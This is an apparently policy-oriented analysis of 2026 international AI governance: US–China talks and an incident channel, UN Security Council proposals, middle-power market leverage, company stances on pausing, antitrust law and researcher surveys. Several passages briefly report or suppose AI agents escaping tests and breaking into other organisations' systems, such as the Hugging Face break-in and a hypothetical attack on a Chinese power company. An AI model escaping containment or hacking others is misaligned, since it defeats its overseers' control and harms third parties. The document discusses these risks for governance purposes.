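China acknowledges the risks. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese AI law includes the same broad categories of risk as the international scientific reports. In July, a Chinese research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models.

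The experts disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take the possibility of a catastrophe. Some thought policymakers would need to see evidence of human-level AI before taking it seriously, while others thought recent American models and policies had already begun to change their minds. None of the Chinese initiatives described here would let a foreign government check what a Chinese developer is training.

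### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. In July, Reuters reported plans for talks in September, which would be the two countries' first official dialogue on AI under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

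Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI by November.

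The White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Chinese reports of the leaders' November meeting still refer to artificial intelligence.

The American account is more specific than the Chinese one. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Chinese account of the November meeting presents AI, trade and drug control as parts of a wider relationship.

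It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments may count that as the exchange. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The most concrete result became public a day later, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that this was not in any written statement after the talks. Bessent described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering a "major military operation". The first wording would cover an air defence system that fires at an incoming missile within seconds, but the second probably would not.

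The new understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer could approve every recommendation within a few seconds, which would comply with the agreement's wording but defeat its purpose.

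The incident channel could help governments distinguish accidents from attacks. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might assume that the US government had ordered it. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers know what to look for. The warning would also be fairly credible, since governments rarely invent embarrassing failures by their own companies.

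But each government chooses what to report on the channel, so neither can use it to check whether the other is keeping a promise. Governments can also share only what they know, and unless incidents during testing must be reported, American officials might learn of a break-in too late to warn anyone. The channel may not be working yet, since Bessent said in November that the two countries were still setting it up.

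The dispute over chips is getting worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. To comply with the rental restrictions, cloud companies must know who their customers are, which a monitoring scheme would also require. Because the United States is using this information to hold China back, Beijing may come to suspect any later request for it.

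### The Security Council meeting

The UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the invited speakers asked for:

- **Yoshua Bengio** wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats.
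- **Sam Altman** asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing emerging threats.
- **Dario Amodei** suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, common tests, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
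- **Clement Delangue**, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step. He also called for wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies and countries would not control the technology.

All four wanted better incident reporting, so it is probably the easiest request for governments to act on. Delangue's version, which calls for publishing full traces, is the most demanding. The traces would help defenders everywhere learn from a break-in, but they could also show attackers a method that works, so companies would probably have to remove some details or delay publication.

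Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Taken literally, this is as strict as the safety cases in the 2024 consensus paper. But two days earlier, his company had ruled out approval requirements in its proposal for international standards. Without such requirements, each company would judge its own evidence.

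Amodei's proposals to the Council did not include a speed limit, although he had called for one eleven days earlier. He may have concluded that the Council would not consider it, since the United States and China both have a veto. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be much easier to accept, partly because a 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons. That treaty has no inspectorate, so the verification he asked for would add more than another ban.

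The permanent members responded most clearly through their actions after the Council meeting. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel within days. France organised the Paris Call, and the Élysée says the Council meeting helped lay the groundwork for it. At the Brookings meeting in July, experts had doubted that the UN would achieve anything substantial that autumn unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific issues. The incident channel is a modest example of such cooperation, but the two governments arranged it between themselves.

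### Europe, Japan and India

The European Union has the strongest binding rules, and the Commission also supports an international agency. At the Global Dialogue in July, its representative called for a credible, independent scientific basis for policy. But the EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, by 16 months. The delay does not affect the separate duties for frontier models, but it makes it harder for the EU to claim that it resists pressure from industry. No one from the EU is on the French presidency's list of participants in the Paris meeting, as reported by ABC Color.

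France prefers to convene governments and companies together. It invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to the G7 summit at Évian in June, and many of the same companies took part in the Paris meeting. France did not join the Norwegian and Finnish call, probably for reasons other than disagreement, since the Paris Call approvingly cites that call as groundwork.

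Britain plans to make AI a top priority of its G20 presidency in 2027. According to Libnanews (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise and wants to advance international standards while promoting uses of AI such as cancer and dementia treatment. The main advantage of the G20 is that the United States, China, India and the EU are all members. However, it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text it disliked. The G20 is more likely to agree on common testing methods than on limits on development.

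Japan wants closer technical cooperation on assessing risks, drawing on its own safety institute. Prime Minister Takaichi has insisted that states may take different approaches to monitoring, which suggests that Japan would accept shared methods more readily than a common inspectorate. Japan also relies on the United States for its security and signed the San Francisco Declaration.

India joined Pax Silica in February and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but it signed neither of the two texts on frontier AI risks. Hindustan Times says the declaration's real test will be whether it improves its members' access to chips, critical minerals and energy infrastructure. For a large country still building its AI industry, such access is probably a more immediate concern than an agency that would mostly inspect laboratories in other countries.

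### Countries without frontier developers

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, a treaty that would be open to every UN member. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. Countries would begin with comparable testing methods and sharing incident reports across borders.

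By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action asking the UN General Assembly to start negotiating a convention. Biometric Update notes that a convention would still have to settle whether countries recognise one another's evaluations and whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

Poorer countries also have reason to fear that monitoring could lock in the leading countries' advantage. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Miailhe gives the same percentages without limiting them to those supercomputers. The panel argues that countries with little computing power lack both access to AI and influence over how it develops.

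Whether monitoring would make the divide worse depends on the rules. A cap on training compute that is no lower than what the leaders have already used holds them back while others catch up. A lower cap, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, preserves their lead, because the owners of existing models could keep using them while newcomers could not build anything comparable. Belfield's plan to sell chips only to countries with certified regulation would also be hardest on governments that cannot afford expert regulators.

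Funding for those regulators and votes on the rules would each address part of the complaint. Developing countries already have some presence in technical bodies. At the June meeting of the ITU group that writes security standards, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries eligible for World Bank support. But attending such meetings is less useful to a country whose experts have never had access to a frontier model.

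### Whether middle powers could use their markets

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers to gain more influence without waiting for the United States or China. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety. Companies that wanted to sell there would have to accept testing before deployment and independent audits. The coalition would also share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents.

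An example shows why the coalition's members would need to act together. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $50 billion a year, including $15 billion from the coalition, of which $1.5 billion comes from one member. If testing, audits and a short delay cost the developer $500 million a year, it would gain by complying even if it only kept that one country's market.

But the single country could not demand much more, because the developer would leave rather than accept conditions costing it more than $1.5 billion, about 3% of its profits elsewhere. It would accept up to $15 billion in costs, about 43% of its profits elsewhere, to avoid leaving the whole coalition. So a large coalition might in theory get a company to slow down, while one country could expect little more than tests and reports.

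The threat also has to be credible. If the coalition's customers pay $30 billion a year for a service worth $60 billion to them, a ban would cost them $30 billion in lost benefits, twice what it would cost the developer. The developer might reasonably expect the coalition to give in. Competition makes the threat more credible because customers who can switch to a rival that complies lose much less. The coalition should therefore try to win over one or two leading companies first.

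The American government is a bigger obstacle than the companies. It could respond with tariffs or withhold American models, and after the 18-day shutdown in June, no government can dismiss the second possibility as remote. India, Japan and South Korea have just signed an American declaration on AI supply chains, so they would risk more than access to the models. A few countries would also be tempted to stay out of the coalition to attract businesses that wanted a banned model.

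Rules on market access have two gaps. They cannot keep out a model whose weights anyone can download, although they could stop companies from selling services based on it. Testing before deployment misses models that a company uses only internally. The coalition could partly close the second gap by making access depend on the developer's conduct as well as its product. A company could then sell products only if it reported serious incidents from its internal tests.

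Denying market access is probably the best form of pressure available to middle powers, and the EU can already do a version of this, since the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. It would also help institutes like AISI, which now depend on developers' goodwill, because a company that refused to hand over a model for testing could not sell it. A coalition of middle powers would do best to start by requiring tests and incident reports, which are a small burden on companies. Trying to force a slowdown would give developers much more reason to leave and the United States much more reason to retaliate.

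### Dates ahead

The UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. The meeting is meant to build political support for the second Global Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027 alongside a review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly has not authorised any sessions of the Dialogue after that one, so its members will have to decide whether to continue it. Supporters of Singapore's convention could use either meeting to seek backing for formal negotiations.

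G20 leaders will meet in Miami in December, before Britain takes over the presidency. The next AI summit is in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive there with a joint safety agenda and clear red lines. They would have about six months to agree on what to require of companies.

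## How companies and researchers have responded

AI companies have also split over these proposals. All seven Western developers in the table signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, so their rows cover only later positions. Dates are in 2026 unless stated otherwise.

| Developer | Endorsed | Declined, dropped or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Compulsory testing (June); pacing (12 September); Paris Call (9 November) | Dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards (February) |
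| **OpenAI** | An international forum on AI rules (June); pacing in principle (12 September); Paris Call (9 November) | Ruled out licences and approval requirements in its standards proposal (21 September) |
| **Google** | A version of pacing, through the head of Google DeepMind (12 September) | Had not signed the Paris Call (November) |
| **Meta** | Independent evaluators (September) | Opposed a coordinated slowdown (September); had not signed the Paris Call (November) |
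| **Microsoft** | Open-weight models (July); Paris Call (9 November) | |
| **Mistral AI** | Paris Call (9 November) | Had not published a full safety framework (June) |
| **xAI, now SpaceXAI** | Pacing, through Elon Musk (12 September) | Had not signed the Paris Call (November) |
| **Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI** | Seoul commitments (2024) | Had published no safety framework (December 2025); had not signed the Paris Call (November) |
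| **DeepSeek, Alibaba** | | Had signed neither the Seoul commitments (December 2025) nor the Paris Call (November) |

The entries on pacing are based on essays and posts by chief executives, which commit their companies to very little. A missing signature on the Paris Call is weak evidence of opposition, because it is still open for signature.

Quartz (2026) describes a divide between companies that promote open-weight models, which anyone can download, and companies that want stricter oversight of the most powerful systems. It puts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Musk on the first side and OpenAI and Anthropic on the second. The positions in the table match this divide only loosely, since Microsoft signed the Paris Call and Musk supported pacing.

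OpenAI and Anthropic also want different things from governments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked in June for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the G7 summit the same month that AI safety should not be left to technology companies. However, OpenAI's September proposal did not include any official power to stop a release.

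### Pauses and delays in 2026

Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported in July. In August OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause and new security controls, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). It also paused some development of its next model, Astra, but still planned to release it. Axios wrote that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

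Two weeks is long enough to repair a test environment, but it barely affects the pace of AI. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months, so two weeks of progress adds about 8%.

Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and in November Anthropic pushed its next model back to January. These cases show that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But each company decided for itself when to resume, and outsiders had to rely on its own account of what had stopped.

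In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In June, it published an essay making the case for a conditional promise instead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

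The two-party example supports this reasoning, because a party that holds back while the other races gets the worst result. But it was easier to hold Anthropic to its old pledge, because outsiders only had to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. A conditional promise doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until somebody can verify what several competitors are doing.

### Zuckerberg's case against a coordinated slowdown

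Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days after Amodei proposed one. He wrote that every company has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he said of the Muse delay, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). In his view, customers will refuse to use agents that ignore their instructions, and companies will have to pay for the harm they cause. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he also wants more independent evaluators.

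These incentives work well for ordinary product faults but are weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI never meant to sell and a victim that was not testing it. Liability is also weakest for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to accept a delay that cost $20 billion and removed the risk, even though the public would gain far more.

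Zuckerberg worries more about a few companies or people controlling very capable AI. He criticises developers that train more advanced models without releasing them (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*). Many supporters of monitoring share this worry, but they would require developers to report on their internal models rather than release them. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable (Fortune, 2026).

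Zuckerberg's most useful suggestion is that companies commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He says Meta has already done so. This resembles the AI Futures Project's plan to reserve most compute for outside customers. Meta probably gives up less by making this commitment than its rivals would, because it can use its chips to run AI on Facebook and Instagram. Such a promise would slow the race only if outsiders could check how each company used its chips, which requires some of the coordination Zuckerberg considers unnecessary.

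### When a slowdown becomes a cartel

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harms. Price-fixing and limits on output are usually illegal *per se*, so courts do not consider the companies' reasons for them. A joint pause looks like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

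Felstead, a researcher on antitrust and AI, shows that the legal risk depends on how a pause is designed. He draws on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, and others working on similar models pause too. The table also includes the sharing of technical warnings, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses.

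| Arrangement | Risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| **Companies share technical warnings** about attacks and weaknesses | Low; American agencies accepted similar exchanges on cybersecurity in 2014 |
| **Each company decides alone** whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Each company hires the same auditor**, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, since one company's failed test still stops another's work |
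| **The companies sign a joint agreement** to pause | High; a court might refuse to consider the safety argument |
| **A law requires the pause** | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause reliable, but they also make it legally dangerous because they would help a claimant prove that an agreement exists.

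Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a justification. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never did business with them. A company's lawyers might still advise against the risk, since a losing defendant can owe three times the damage it caused.

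Other lawyers see less of a problem. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and increase output. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their own case by talking about slowing down. He says in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that they could have described the work as developing common safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect.

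Clubic also describes a European precedent in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could make the same mistake if they agreed not to exceed a common safety standard. A shared minimum that each company remains free to exceed is legally safer.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety with each other for weeks, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to do so. He is probably right about such discussions, since sharing a software weakness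 is very different from agreeing on a release date.

American officials were unenthusiastic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any company with a specific concern. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

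The government could publish guidance on which forms of cooperation it considers lawful, or review a plan in advance. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but states and private claimants could still sue. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Supporting the same idea in public does not prove an agreement, but the case could deter executives from discussing the pace of development at all.

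Felstead considers a law requiring pauses the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A treaty that each country writes into its own law should have much the same effect.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

The most detailed account of what researchers think is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

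The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 main questions. Participants explained how they expected AI to speed up AI research and whether they thought this could lead to an intelligence explosion. They also discussed whether companies would release such systems, what risks they saw, and whether governments should set red lines.

Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would amplify other dangers, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though 16 doubted that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned a shortage of compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned a shortage of data. Fifteen thought choosing good research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

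Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants' explanations for this difference lend support to both sides. Company researchers have watched earlier predictions of obstacles fail, but people who expect automated research are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics have seen decades of failed promises about AI, but one said that raising the subject can get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

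Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or government. This is a good reason to require reports on internal models. The paper's summary gives the number expecting more internal use as 17 of 25, apparently because it includes less definite answers.

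Participants were divided on red lines. A precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. One former company researcher pointed out that an early limit could block useful work and a late one would come after the danger. Reporting requirements were much more popular, including among people who opposed fixed limits.

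The study is more useful for understanding why researchers disagree than for measuring how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 14% took part. They found many of the invitees by searching for work on intelligence explosions or by asking earlier participants for names. One author alone developed the categories for the answers. Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts, although some participants worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The interviews took place before the break-ins of 2026, so they cannot show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

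### Doubts about rapid acceleration

Some researchers think the acceleration these proposals prepare for will never happen. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has long argued that fundamental constraints and diminishing returns will stop AI from rapidly improving itself beyond human control. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves the question more open and describes two ways the process could stall. Developers may be unable to produce enough good feedback for AI systems to learn from, or each round of improvement may need far more resources than the last. Work in the physical world, such as making better chips, would also slow the process down.

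These are serious objections to any plan that assumes an intelligence explosion, including a years-long cap, but weaker objections to monitoring. *From AGI to ASI* suggests looking for regular patterns in early data that would predict where self-improvement levels off. Companies hold most of that data, so a sceptic should want them to report it. The Hugging Face break-in did not require an intelligence explosion, so the case for incident reports does not depend on one.

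Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected fairly gradual progress, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk of human extinction "not unreasonable". Christiano's warning carries some weight because it departs from his earlier view, but both statements are personal judgments rather than measurements.

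### Resilience instead of restriction

In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that a society that relies on them will be badly prepared when they fail. Email filters and browsers, for example, are better places to stop phishing than the model, which often cannot distinguish a fraudulent email from a legitimate one when writing it.

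Their argument is strongest against low compute limits and long bans. But people need time and information to build defences. Suppose attackers get a new capability eight months after the leading developer does, and defenders need twelve months to prepare. Society is then exposed for four months even if defenders start as soon as the leading developer has the capability, and for seven if they hear about it three months late. Prompt reporting would remove the three-month delay, and slower development could shorten the other four months of exposure.

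Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, so they agree with much of the monitoring agenda. They disagree with its supporters mainly about harms for which defences may come too late. A company can fix software within days, but a new pathogen could spread widely before anyone has a vaccine, and nobody knows how to recover from a permanent loss of control over AI.

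### Large companies and open models

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's proposals to letting brand-name drugmakers design the approval process for generics, and argues that the rules would protect established companies and restrict open models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that the rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" behind an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for a waiver a pretext for a cartel.

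Gomez's company signed the Paris Call two months later, as did Hugging Face and Mistral, which both support open models. This is consistent with his objection to how large companies might make the rules. The signatures suggest that smaller developers will accept common standards if they help write them. Kahn also points out that regulation need not cause stagnation, since many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

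Open models are harder to fit into a testing regime because nobody can recall them if testers miss a danger. A regulator therefore has good reason to test them more strictly, including after deliberate attempts to remove their safeguards. Even a fair regulator would thus impose a heavier burden on open developers. A high threshold for testing would exempt small models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer. For larger models, a developer could offer supervised access for several months before releasing the weights, which would delay the benefits of openness but not prevent them.

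### The weakness of voluntary promises

Other critics think the existing texts require too little. A column in Deccan Herald dismissed the 2025 Paris summit's declaration as a set of "hazy goals", and CeSIA made a similar complaint about the Paris Call. The record so far mostly supports them. OpenAI's 2026 pause followed a break-in rather than a promise, and Anthropic's policy change shows that a company can withdraw a commitment that only it can enforce.

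Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply, as with the Paris Call, that voluntary texts sometimes become law and that stricter ones would attract fewer signatures. This argument is less convincing for companies that now say voluntary action is inadequate. Those companies could promise to support a specific bill, with dates and penalties, and to keep following its requirements if it doesn't pass.
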